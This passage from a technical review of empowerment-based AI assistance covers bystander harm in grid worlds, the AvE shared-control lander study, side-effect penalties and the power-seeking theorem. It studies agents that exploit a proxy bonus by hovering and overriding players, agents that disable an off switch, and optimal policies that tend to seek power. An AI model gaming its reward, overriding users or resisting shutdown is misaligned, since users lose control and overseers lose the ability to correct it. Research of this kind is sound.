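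The paper also includes a theorem about when these losses add up. Suppose the trained assistant chooses actions that trade the bystander's influence for the user's more often than the reference assistant does, by a discounted total of $\eta$. If each such choice costs the bystander at least $\delta_B$, and everything else the assistant does differently gives back at most $\epsilon$, then

$$D_B \ge \eta\,\delta_B - \epsilon$$

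If 5 extra choices each take 0.2 bits from the bystander and at most 0.4 bits in total are given back, the bystander loses at least 0.6 bits. The result mostly just adds up these losses and subtracts what is returned. To use it, a designer would have to know $\epsilon$ in advance, which is about as difficult as knowing the total loss. In practice, it gives designers a reason to look at how often the assistant makes these trades, rather than at the layout alone.

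### How far the rates apply elsewhere

The program that generated the layouts started the user in a confined spot surrounded by boxes and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's path to their goal. This makes sense for testing assistance, since a user who is already free needs no help. But it also means that the user had a lot to gain, often when the bystander had a lot to lose. The rates describe these unusual layouts, and would probably be lower in spaces where people seldom need the same passage.

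The empowerment score was also a rough estimate. For each possible first action, the program simulated that action and then two steps in which everyone moved at random, and recorded where the person ended up. It then computed the mutual information between the first action and the final position. In an open corridor where a person can step left, stay put or step right, this gives 0.33 bits. The true three-step empowerment is $\log_2 7 = 2.81$ bits, because the person can choose to end up in any of seven cells. Most of the difference comes from the two random steps, which count as noise although the person could have chosen them too.

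The three-step horizon also favours the middle of a 5-by-5 grid. A person can reach 21 of the 25 cells within three steps from the centre, but only 10 from a corner. An assistant trained this way has a reason to keep its user near the centre, whether or not the user wants to be there. The experiments don't show how much of the harm to bystanders would disappear with a longer horizon or a better estimate.

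According to the appendix, the "goal inference" assistant could observe the user's goal, so the comparison shows what happens when an assistant knows the goal. An assistant that had to infer the goal might keep several routes open while it was unsure, or might block the bystander for the sake of a goal the user didn't have.

The definition counts any loss of influence, however small, so the rates measure how often bystanders lost influence but not how much. The simulated bystanders followed a fixed path-planning rule, whereas real people might ask the robot to move or learn to avoid it.

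### Adding the bystander to the score

Yang and colleagues tested assistants on 110 layouts in which each person had to fetch a key before going to the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. One remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In those 106 layouts, doing so increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the other 48%. The bystander's reward rose significantly, but the user's fell.

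The logarithm in empowerment helps explain this drawback. Suppose moving a box takes the user from 4 reachable places to 8, and the bystander from 16 to 8. The user gains 1 bit and the bystander loses 1 bit, so the sum doesn't change and the assistant has no reason to help. If the bystander counted for half as much, the assistant would move the box for a net gain of half a bit.

Summing people's empowerment in bits also favours whoever has fewer options. A second reachable place adds 1 bit for someone who has one, while an eleventh adds 0.14 bits for someone who has ten. Summing end-state counts treats both gains as equal. Replacing empowerment with a count in a joint score therefore changes how the assistant divides its help between people, even in a deterministic world, where both measures rank any one person's states identically.

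Yang and colleagues weighted both people equally and acknowledge that there is no correct answer to check the weights against. They suggest that an assistant that accepts a worse result for its user might be better for society, but that this depends on whose interests it ought to serve. They also warn that the method becomes harder to use with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what actions each of them can take.

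A designer could instead keep the user's score as the objective and forbid actions that take any bystander's score below a set level. The assistant could then help freely wherever people don't compete for space. Yang and colleagues didn't test such a limit, and the designer would still have to decide how much influence each bystander should keep.

Measuring harm to a bystander is much easier than deciding how to trade it off. The program that scores the user can also score a bystander without changing the assistant's reward. In Disempower-Grid, training one assistant in one layout takes about three minutes on a single graphics card, so a designer can compare several objectives and horizons before choosing.

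## Training a shared-control assistant on the variance measure

Du and colleagues tested assistants trained on AvE's variance measure, first in a grid with a simulated person and then with 20 people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The second test shows whether such an assistant helps real people, which comparing scores on small grids can't show. In the game, an assistant that mainly pursued the variance measure kept the spacecraft in the air, so an assistant's usefulness depends heavily on the rest of its reward.

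### The reward and what the assistant observes

AvE trains the assistant by reinforcement learning on the reward

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c \times \text{score}$$

The first term covers what the assistant should do regardless of what the person wants, such as avoiding collisions. The score estimates the person's empowerment in the current state, and the weight $c$ sets how much the score counts. The assistant treats the person's moves as part of how the world changes from one step to the next, with no separate model of how the person chooses them.

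In the grid, the assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. It assumes the person can move into any free neighbouring cell. In the game, it sees the lander's state and the player's last 20 commands, but not the two flags that mark the landing site.

The game's reward, however, depends on the flags because it includes a bonus for landing between them. One reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper pointed out that an assistant with this bonus and a record of the player's commands can learn to infer the landing site. The researchers agreed, but replied that the assistant needs no list of candidate goals and that the bonus is necessary because pursuing the variance score alone can make assistance fail. The game therefore tests variance only as an addition to a goal-based reward.

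### Freeing a trapped person

The simulated person in the grid heads straight for a goal but can't move the blocks in the way. The assistant can move a block to any adjacent open space. In one setup, two blocks trap the person in a corner, and in the other, four blocks surround them in the centre. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials of each setup with random goals, and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

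They compared the two spread measures with goal inference. The small candidate set had two goals, and the large one had every cell in the grid. The table shows how often the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in successful trials:

| Assistant | Corner | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
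| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| End-state count | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| End-state variance | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

Du and colleagues label the count-based row "Empowerment", although the measure is a sampled count of end states, and they use the same word for the variance in the section on the game. They did not train an assistant in either experiment on a channel capacity computed with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

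Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal, either because it had guessed wrong or because it was still unsure. The person then walked up to the block and waited. Since they had stopped moving, the assistant learned nothing more about what they wanted, and neither acted until time ran out. An assistant that maximises the count would move that block to give the person another cell to enter. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods for this reason.

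A better version of goal inference might also avoid this failure. When a person walks up to a block and stands there, that is strong evidence that they want to be where the block is. An assistant that took this into account, and had that cell on its list of possible goals, could move the block away. The 50% success rate therefore partly reflects how this version interprets waiting. A reviewer asked exactly how it updates its probabilities, but the published description gives no formula.

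Leaving out the failures also makes goal inference look faster than it was. If a failed trial counts as 1,000 steps, goal inference's average in the corner, with every cell as a candidate goal, rises from 4.35 to about 104 steps. The average for variance rises only from 8.79 to about 19, because it failed just once. When both succeed, variance takes about four more steps than goal inference, but a person who might otherwise stay trapped would probably accept the delay.

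The grid suits spread measures because the person starts out trapped and could want any cell, so almost anything that frees them helps. Another reviewer noted that increasing the number of reachable states directly raises the chance of reaching the goal in both of Du and colleagues' tasks. The grid isn't a hard test of whether an assistant would leave someone alone when they choose to go somewhere confined.

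### How the player and the program share the controls

The second experiment used the game Lunar Lander, in which the craft has a main engine and two side thrusters. A program called the copilot helps the player. AvE's copilot builds on the one in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), which learns to estimate the total reward that would follow each of the six possible actions, given the state of the craft and the player's input.

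The copilot doesn't simply take the best action, because players steer by watching what their commands do, and ignoring the commands would make them steer worse. It subtracts the lowest of the six values from all of them, and then keeps every action $a$ that satisfies

$$Q'(s,a) \ge (1-\alpha)\,Q'(s,a^*)$$

where $Q'$ is the value after the subtraction and $a^*$ is the best action. From these it takes the action most like the player's command. With $\alpha = 0$, the copilot considers only the best action, and with $\alpha = 1$ it always obeys the player.

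Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6, as in Reddy and colleagues' own user study, and the player fires the left thruster with the main engine off. The adjusted values are:

| Action | Value | At least 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Right thruster and main engine | 10 | Yes |
| Left thruster and main engine | 7 | Yes |
| Main engine only | 5 | Yes |
| Left thruster only (the player's command) | 3 | No |
| Right thruster only | 1 | No |
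| Nothing | 0 | No |

The copilot fires the left thruster and the main engine. It keeps the player's steering but slows the descent, although steering right would have had a higher value.

AvE adds $c$ times the variance to the reward that these values predict. It estimates the variance from ten random rollouts from each state the craft visits in training. The random actions go straight to the lander without passing through the copilot, so the score measures how widely the craft's end states could spread under random thrust. A copilot that ignored every command would therefore get the same bonus in the same state as one that followed them all. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the player's empowerment and the copilot's are coupled because both control the same lander. The rule for choosing actions and the reward for landing at a site that only the player can see keep the copilot responsive.

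### Results with simulated pilots

Du and colleagues first trained an autopilot that could see the flags, and then made four flawed versions of it to stand in for players. The "noop" pilot does nothing. The "laggy" one repeats its last action 85% of the time, and the "noisy" one takes a wrong action 30% of the time. The "sensor" pilot steers left or right towards the site but never uses the main engine. For each of these pilots, the researchers trained one copilot with the bonus and one without, then tested every pilot with every copilot over 100 landings, averaged across 10 random seeds. These are the landing rates for each pilot's best pairing:

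| Pilot | No copilot | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Laggy | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Sensor | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The autopilot without any flaws landed 58.2% of the time. The bonus made the largest difference for the noisy pilot, which did worse with an ordinary copilot than alone, and almost no difference for the laggy pilot. The rates in both copilot columns come from the best copilot for each pilot, so they are somewhat higher than a designer should expect from a copilot chosen in advance.

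In the noop row, the pilot never issues a command, so the rise from 5.9% to 9.7% must come from the copilot flying better by itself, not from the bonus making the pilot's commands more effective.

### Results with people

The 20 participants practised for 25 episodes and then played 50 with each copilot. The order varied between participants, and nobody told them how the two copilots differed. Each copilot had already trained for 500 episodes with the laggy pilot and continued to learn while the participant played. On average, participants landed successfully in 17% of episodes without the bonus and 33% with it, a significant difference ($p < 0.0001$).

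This is good evidence that the bonus improved this copilot. It doesn't show how much either copilot helped, because the comparison didn't include people playing alone. Reddy and colleagues did include that condition in their study of 12 people, and every participant landed significantly more often with the copilot. However, they had strengthened the lander's legs to make the game easier, so their results can't show how much these two copilots helped.

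A reviewer also doubted whether the copilots learned anything from 50 episodes with a person after 500 with a simulated pilot. Du and colleagues didn't report how well the copilots worked before they trained with a person, which would have answered this. The improvement could have come entirely from the earlier training. If so, the method would be easier to use, because a designer could train the copilot in a simulator and wouldn't need to compute scores while someone plays.

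After playing, participants rated seven statements about each copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement, shortened | With the bonus | Without | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| It often overrode useful controls | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| It did not give enough assistance | 3 | 3.45 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
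| It gave too much assistance | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| It improved over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
| It made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| It increased my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

If the bonus made no difference and the answers to the seven questions were independent, there would still be a 30% chance that at least one p-value fell below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction used here multiplies each p-value by seven to account for this. After the correction, the only significant difference is that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier.

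The first row matters most because the method is meant to increase people's control. It has the largest difference in the survey, 1.1 points, but this isn't significant after correction. The correction is strict and the sample is small, so a real gain is still plausible. Du and colleagues report from the comments that participants felt the copilot with the bonus steadied the lander but gave them less control of the left and right thrusters. Most could adapt to this because a slower craft was easier to guide to the site.

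Participants also answered two more questions comparing the copilots directly. The most common answer was a strong preference for the one with the bonus, but the average was only 4.9, where 4 is neutral. The standard deviation was 2, so some participants must have preferred the other copilot or seen little difference.

### Setting the weight

The user study used a weight of $c = 0.001$, the best value from the sweep with simulated pilots. Du and colleagues found that a larger weight generally made the copilot favor stability. When the weight was too large, the copilot overrode the player and kept the lander hovering, so it never landed.

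A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the craft is ready to land, landing pays $L$ once, and the variance is $V$ on every step in the air and zero on the ground. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, hovering indefinitely is worth $cV/(1-\gamma)$. The copilot does better by hovering when

$$c > \frac{L(1-\gamma)}{V}$$

With $L = 100$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $V = 50$, the limit is 0.02. A weight of 0.001 is safely below it, and a weight of 10 is 500 times the limit. The penalty for running out of time hardly changes this, because a penalty of 100 that is 800 steps away has a discounted value of only 0.03.

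The limit drops when the copilot can't reliably infer where the player wants to land. If an attempt succeeds 60% of the time and a crash is penalized by 100, the expected reward for trying is 20 instead of 100, and the limit falls from 0.02 to 0.004. Below a 50% success rate, hovering has a higher expected reward than trying to land, even without the bonus. Reddy and colleagues' copilot may have behaved similarly when it flew with a pilot that did nothing, since it succeeded in only 2.6% of episodes but crashed in only 15.6%.

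The rule for sharing the controls then imposes the copilot's preference on the player. When the bonus dominates the action values, the value of a command to descend falls too far below that of the best action, and the copilot replaces the command. A designer can raise $\alpha$ so that the copilot accepts more of the player's commands, but it will then also accept more of their mistakes.

A designer should tune the weight again whenever the units, horizon, discount factor or landing reward change, since each affects the limit. During the sweep, the designer should record how often the craft runs out of time as well as how often it crashes. A copilot that hovers rarely crashes, so a weight that is far too large would look safe if judged by crashes alone.

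Another option is potential-based shaping, a standard technique that rewards changes in the score instead of its level. The bonus becomes $c\,(\gamma V' - V)$, where $V$ and $V'$ are the variances in the current and next states. If the score counts as zero once the episode ends, the discounted bonuses add up to the same total whatever the copilot does, so hovering earns nothing extra. Shaping can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Comparing it with the ordinary bonus would show whether AvE's copilot did better because it learned faster or because the ordinary bonus changed its objective.

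### Goals that require giving up options

Hovering is an extreme case of a more general problem. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper observed that the closer the lander gets to its goal, the more often rollouts end in the same place, so the variance falls just as the player is about to succeed. The researchers replied with the example of a goal inside a tunnel, which a person can reach only by losing empowerment, and said they don't claim that empowerment alone solves every assistive task.

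Exact empowerment has the same problem, so a more accurate estimate wouldn't fix it. A longer horizon helps if the person can walk back out of the tunnel, as in the earlier corridor example. But a landing ends the game, so a longer horizon adds nothing to count. The same is true of signing a contract, sending a message or going to sleep for the night.

AvE deals with this by rewarding the copilot for success, which is possible in a game because the program can check whether the craft is between the flags. A household robot usually has no such check. Its designer could instead limit what the robot may do to raise its score, for example by letting it clear obstacles but never block a person's way or cancel their command. The robot then couldn't keep someone out of a tunnel, even though doing so would raise its score.

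### Wider options or steadier flight

Du and colleagues see it as an advantage that the copilot learned to stabilise the craft from the bonus, without a rule telling it to fly steadily. But this makes the result hard to interpret. The bonus may have helped because it kept more landing sites within the player's reach, or because a slow, level craft crashes less often whatever the player wants.

In a simplified lander, the variance mostly rewards avoiding crashes. The craft's position at the end of a rollout is its starting position, plus the distance it would coast, plus the effect of the random thrusts. The first two are the same in every rollout, so they add no variance. A fast craft in open air therefore scores the same as a slow one.

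Near the ground, falling fast lowers the variance of a craft's final height. Suppose two craft are 30 metres up, the horizon is 10 seconds, and random thrusts, which cancel gravity on average, give the final height a standard deviation of 4 metres. The first craft is stationary, so its variance is 16. The second is falling at 5 metres per second and hits the ground in nearly every rollout, so its variance is close to zero. At 200 metres, neither would reach the ground, and both variances would be 16. A simple penalty for descending too fast near the ground would give the copilot much the same incentive.

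Other copilots have learned to stabilise the craft without a spread measure. Reddy and colleagues' reward penalised speed and tilt directly, and their participants found the copilot helpful for avoiding crashes but too aggressive in steadying the craft. Much of the copilot's help also didn't depend on training with a pilot. The laggy pilot landed 31% of the time with a copilot trained alongside it and 29% with one trained without any pilot. Du and colleagues say only that their baseline's reward depended on a successful landing. If it had no penalty for speed and tilt, the bonus may have served the same purpose as one, so anyone repeating the study should check the released code.

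*Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that stabilisation can be enough. Its copilot adds a correction to the player's command, and learns to make these corrections as small as possible while keeping a general reward above a set level. The reward penalises crashing, leaving the screen and using fuel, and encourages slow, upright flight. It doesn't refer to the landing site or to the player's options.

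Sixteen people played with this copilot and with a placebo that left their commands unchanged. They landed about 90% of the time with the copilot, and each did significantly better than with the placebo. Without retraining, the copilot also helped them fly to targets floating anywhere on the screen. The 90% isn't comparable with AvE's 33%, because Schaff and Walter's players had continuous controls and their copilot trained for 100 million steps. But the results show that a copilot can help people a great deal, across different goals, without estimating empowerment.

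The method could also stabilise too much. In a drone task, a simulated laggy pilot flying alone reached its target 67.6% of the time and crashed 23.4% of the time. With one of the copilots, it crashed only 0.8% of the time but reached its target only 6% of the time. When 16 people flew the drone with a different copilot, 11 crashed significantly less often and 7 succeeded significantly more often. A common observation was that the copilot steadied the drone by overriding people's commands, so they ran out of time.

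To separate the two explanations, a study could compare the variance bonus with a penalty for speed and tilt, after tuning both weights with equal care. It should include a task where steady flight isn't enough, such as a fast dive, because a copilot that only stabilises might pass the first comparison but would do badly on the dive. The study could also start the craft from the same state several times, with the player aiming for a different site each time, and check whether the craft goes there.

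Du and colleagues compared the bonus with goal inference only in the grid, so their study also doesn't show whether the bonus is better for shared control. In Reddy and colleagues' simulations, a copilot that inferred the landing site did better with the laggy pilot than one that used the pilot's raw commands, as long as the copilot knew the possible sites and roughly how the pilot behaved.

### Other studies with people

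*Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020) uses a similar bonus for a robot that shares space with people. The robot crosses a room to reach its own goal and gets a reward for the empowerment of the people nearby. The method replaces variance with a variational estimate that looks only one step ahead, which neural networks learn during 10,000 simulated episodes. This suggests that Du and colleagues were too pessimistic in ruling out such estimates for reinforcement learning in general, although learning one during a live game would be harder.

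In simulation, the researchers compared their robot with SARL, a strong navigation method that has no empowerment reward, and with a robot that the simulated people couldn't see:

| Robot | Its travel time | People's travel time | Jerkiness of its motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the empowerment reward | 10.9 s | 9.1 s | 0.51 m/s³ |
| SARL | 10.6 s | 10.7 s | 0.77 m/s³ |
| Invisible to people | 11.5 s | 9.1 s | 0.73 m/s³ |

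SARL had learned that people would step aside for it. The robot with the empowerment reward took 0.3 seconds longer but saved people 1.6 seconds on average, so their trips were as short as when they couldn't see a robot. Thirty people then steered a figure across the robot's path in a simulator and rated the robot's social performance from 1 to 10. They rated the empowerment method as more social than the others, according to van der Heiden and colleagues. This is an easier use of the score than shared control, because the robot can usually raise people's empowerment just by keeping out of their way.

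*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* more recently tested a language model assistant with 18 programmers, but it used predictable text rather than end states, and the programmers did not share control of a machine with the assistant.

Some recent shared-control systems infer goals without starting from a fixed list. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people used a joystick to share control of a robot arm that had no prior knowledge of the tasks. The robot worked out possible goals and learned from each person's examples. By the second and third runs, it had reduced how much people had to steer and increased their success. At least for tasks that people repeat, this weakens one of the main arguments for AvE, which is that the true goal may be missing from the assistant's list.

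A new trial of AvE could also have participants rate how hard they had to work. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), 16 novice and experienced participants rated mental demand and effort separately from trust and satisfaction. Du and colleagues' survey has no question about effort, so it can't show whether people found the steadier lander less tiring to fly or had to work harder to steer it.

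## How these measures relate to attainable utility and relative reachability

AvE's copilot hovered because nothing limited how far it could raise its score. Research on side effects uses similar scores to restrict what an agent does. In a typical example, an agent has an ordinary task, such as carrying a box across a room, and its reward doesn't account for a vase in the way. The designer can't list everything the agent shouldn't break, so they penalize actions that change what the agent could do afterwards.

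Two of these penalties are closely related to goal reachability. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how well the agent could still do at other tasks, and relative reachability measures which states it could still reach.

### Two penalties for side effects

Attainable utility is the best expected return an agent could get from a state for a given reward function. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside its real task. For each one, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the return it could get by taking action $a$ and then pursuing that reward as well as possible. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

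$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

The agent then maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $R$ is the reward for the real task and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The division turns the penalty into a share of what the agent could achieve by doing nothing. In Turner and colleagues' tests, finishing the task ended the episode, after which the agent could earn nothing on any auxiliary reward, so this share was 1. An agent that earned 1 for finishing therefore kept $1-\lambda$. At their default weight of 0.67 this was 0.33, and at weights above 1 the agent never finished.

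The method relies on designers to notice and correct a faulty reward. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken the equipment, so the agent should stay able to pursue the correct reward, whatever it turns out to be. The auxiliary set doesn't have to include that reward. Turner and colleagues used auxiliary reward functions that gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1, and five such functions were enough to prevent side effects in their small grids. Their explanation is that an agent's abilities to pursue different rewards tend to rise and fall together. For example, damage to a machine affects every task that uses it.

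Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of steps the agent takes to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$. (Here $R$ stands for reachability, not reward.) Their penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

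$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y} \max\bigl(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\,0\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is a baseline state, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states.

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But that penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a box blocked the agent's path. Under the simpler penalty, the agent took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner, where it got stuck. Relative reachability penalized this more heavily because it cut off more states, and the agent took a longer route that left the box movable.

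### Choosing the baseline

The baseline determines which changes the agent has to pay for. There are three common choices:

- The **starting state** is the state of the world when the agent began.
- The **inaction baseline** is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted.
- The **stepwise inaction baseline** is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

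If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

The inaction baseline avoids this but can lead an agent to undo its own work. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every later step with the vase intact counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further deviation.

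With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the rescue only once, when it receives the reward. However, this baseline can fail to penalize delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the fall is part of the baseline. Both groups therefore simulate the agent doing nothing from then on, once after the action and once after skipping it, and compare the results.

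Turner and colleagues compared several versions on five small grids. The first two columns test for pushing a crate into a corner and bumping into a person. The other three test for disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
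| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Krakovna and colleagues got different results in two cases. Relative reachability passed the vase test when they removed the discounting, because the agent could undo the rescue and so incurred no penalty for it. Their agents with a starting-state baseline also left the off switch alone. They tuned each penalty's weight for each test, whereas Turner and colleagues used a fixed weight here and found that a starting-state agent needed a weight above 1 to pass.

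Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. An assistant steadying someone on a staircase would have a similar problem, because almost any action is better than letting go.

### When attainable utility becomes reachability

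Suppose an auxiliary reward is 1 when the agent first reaches state $y$ and 0 at all other times. If $N$ is the number of steps the agent takes to reach $y$ from $x$, the best expected return from $x$ is $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[\gamma^N]$, which is the discounted reachability of $y$. The agent must receive the reward only once, because otherwise the return would also depend on how long it could stay at $y$.

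AUP and relative reachability therefore measure the same abilities when AUP uses one such reward for each state. They then differ only in whether gains count as well as losses, which baseline the designer uses, and how the penalty is scaled. These choices are independent, and Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it counted gains and used the stepwise baseline.

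The off switch shows why attainable utility preservation penalizes gains as well as losses. If an agent is about to be shut down, disabling the switch increases what it could achieve on nearly every reward function. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from doing this.

Even a penalty on gains works only with the longer simulation. Suppose the agent will shut down in two steps unless it disables the switch, and an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. With $\gamma = 0.996$, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch then, so the difference is only 1. The longer simulation compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing until shutdown, which raises the difference to 250.

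AUP is also easier to compute in larger worlds. Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which means 40,000 values in a world with 200 states. AUP needs one value function for each auxiliary reward, and Turner and colleagues used 30 by default.

### Average ability over many rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses attainable utility to measure how much an agent can do from a state, rather than how much an action changes. Its measure, POWER, is the average optimal value over a distribution of reward functions:

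$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr]$$

Here $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the best return the agent can get from $s$ for reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change, and rescales the result to an average reward per step.

If each reward function gives a reward of 1 per step at a single goal, POWER becomes average goal reachability. An agent that reaches its goal after $N$ steps and stays there gets a discounted return of $\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$, which the POWER formula rescales to $\gamma^{N-1}$. This is the discounted reachability of the goal, with the discount starting one step later. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, POWER approaches the average probability of reaching a goal and staying there. An agent that can do this for four of ten equally likely goals scores 0.4. This matches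 the earlier mean success probability for someone who always acts perfectly.

With random rewards, POWER measures the value of having a choice. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent can settle permanently in any of $k$ states. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, its POWER is the average value of the highest of $k$ draws, or $k/(k+1)$. One state gives 0.5, two give 0.67 and three give 0.75. Empowerment would rank these cases in the same order, but POWER can't exceed 1, however many states there are.

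POWER also does not require choosing a fixed horizon, and it converges as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The paper gives an example where a state's empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it does not converge as the horizon grows.

Like other measures that assume perfect decisions, POWER can overstate what someone can do. A person could choose the winning lottery ticket, but that doesn't give them the power to win. An appendix therefore defines a version that uses the best policy the agent knows. In one example, there are five possible final states, and two of them can each be reached only by a single action among an enormous number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random scores 0.5. Learning to reach the three easy states raises the score to 0.75, and learning to reach all five raises it to 0.83.

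### Why optimal policies tend to keep options open

Suppose going left leads to one room and going right leads to a choice of two, and the person will stay in whichever room they choose. The rooms are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, so there are six ways to assign the values. The left room is best in two of them, and one of the right rooms is best in the other four.

Whenever going left is best, swapping the value of the left room with that of a particular right room makes going right best, so going left can't be better in more than half of the assignments. The paper's theorem generalises this argument to cases where the possibilities after one action contain a copy of those after another, and the person can reach them only by taking those actions. The action with more possibilities is then optimal for at least as many assignments as the other.

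The number of states alone doesn't measure how much choice there is about where to end up. If going right led through ten rooms in single file to one final room, it would offer more states than a fork with two final rooms, but fewer places to end up.

Keeping options open also doesn't always mean choosing the state with more POWER. The paper gives an example with random rewards in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75 and another to a state with 0.67. The first action has only a one-third probability of being optimal, while the second has a two-thirds probability. This is possible because POWER is an average, so large gains for a few reward functions can outweigh small losses for many.

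### From most goals to one person

Franzmeyer and colleagues use the theorem to justify helping someone without knowing what they want. If most rational agents benefit from keeping their options open, a helper that keeps them open will probably be useful. They acknowledge that this guarantees nothing about any particular agent. Even so, they write that an optimal agent will choose the action that leads to more states, which is a stronger claim than the theorem.

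If a helper adds an option without removing any, a perfectly rational person's best possible outcome can't get worse, because they can ignore the new option. This holds without the theorem, which matters more when the helper has to choose which options to keep. Suppose it can keep open either the left room or both right rooms. In four of the six assignments, the person would want it to choose the right rooms, but in the other two, that choice would close the room they value most.

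Counting the assignments doesn't measure how likely each one is for this person, and according to the paper, some may be much more likely than others. If someone has gone to the left room every day for a month, treating all six assignments as equally likely ignores the best evidence about what they want.

The average can also rise while most possible goals become harder to reach. Suppose a person has one of ten equally likely goals. An assistant raises the success rate on two of them from zero to 90% and lowers it on the other eight from 90% to 80%. The average rises from 72% to 82%, but there is an 80% chance that the person's goal has become harder to reach.

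The theorem also assumes optimal behaviour, so it doesn't rule out people making more mistakes when they have more options. It applies to the assistant as well as the person, so an assistant pursuing an ordinary reward may have reason to keep its own options open, even if this conflicts with what the person needs. The paper doesn't settle when this behaviour would take power away from others.

### Four choices behind the measures

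These methods differ in whose abilities they measure, whether they preserve or increase them, what they compare them with, and which goals they include:

| Method | Whose abilities | Aim | Compared with | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | The agent's | Avoid any change | Doing nothing for one step | A set of reward functions |
| Relative reachability | The agent's | Avoid losses | A chosen baseline | Every state |
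| End-state count | The person's | Increase | No baseline | Every state |
| Individual power | The person's | Increase | No baseline | A list of possible goals |

For an assistant, the first choice, whose abilities to measure, matters most. Suppose a robot locks someone in a room and keeps the key. The robot can unlock the door in one step, so its own abilities hardly change and AUP gives it almost no penalty, but the person has lost access to the rest of the house. Measuring the person's abilities instead would fix this example. However, as Yang and colleagues point out, a state can remain reachable even when the person no longer has any influence over whether it is reached.

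*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* describes goal-attainment capability as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. The measure is a discounted probability of success, as in reachability, but its goals can be broader than a single state, as in attainable utility.

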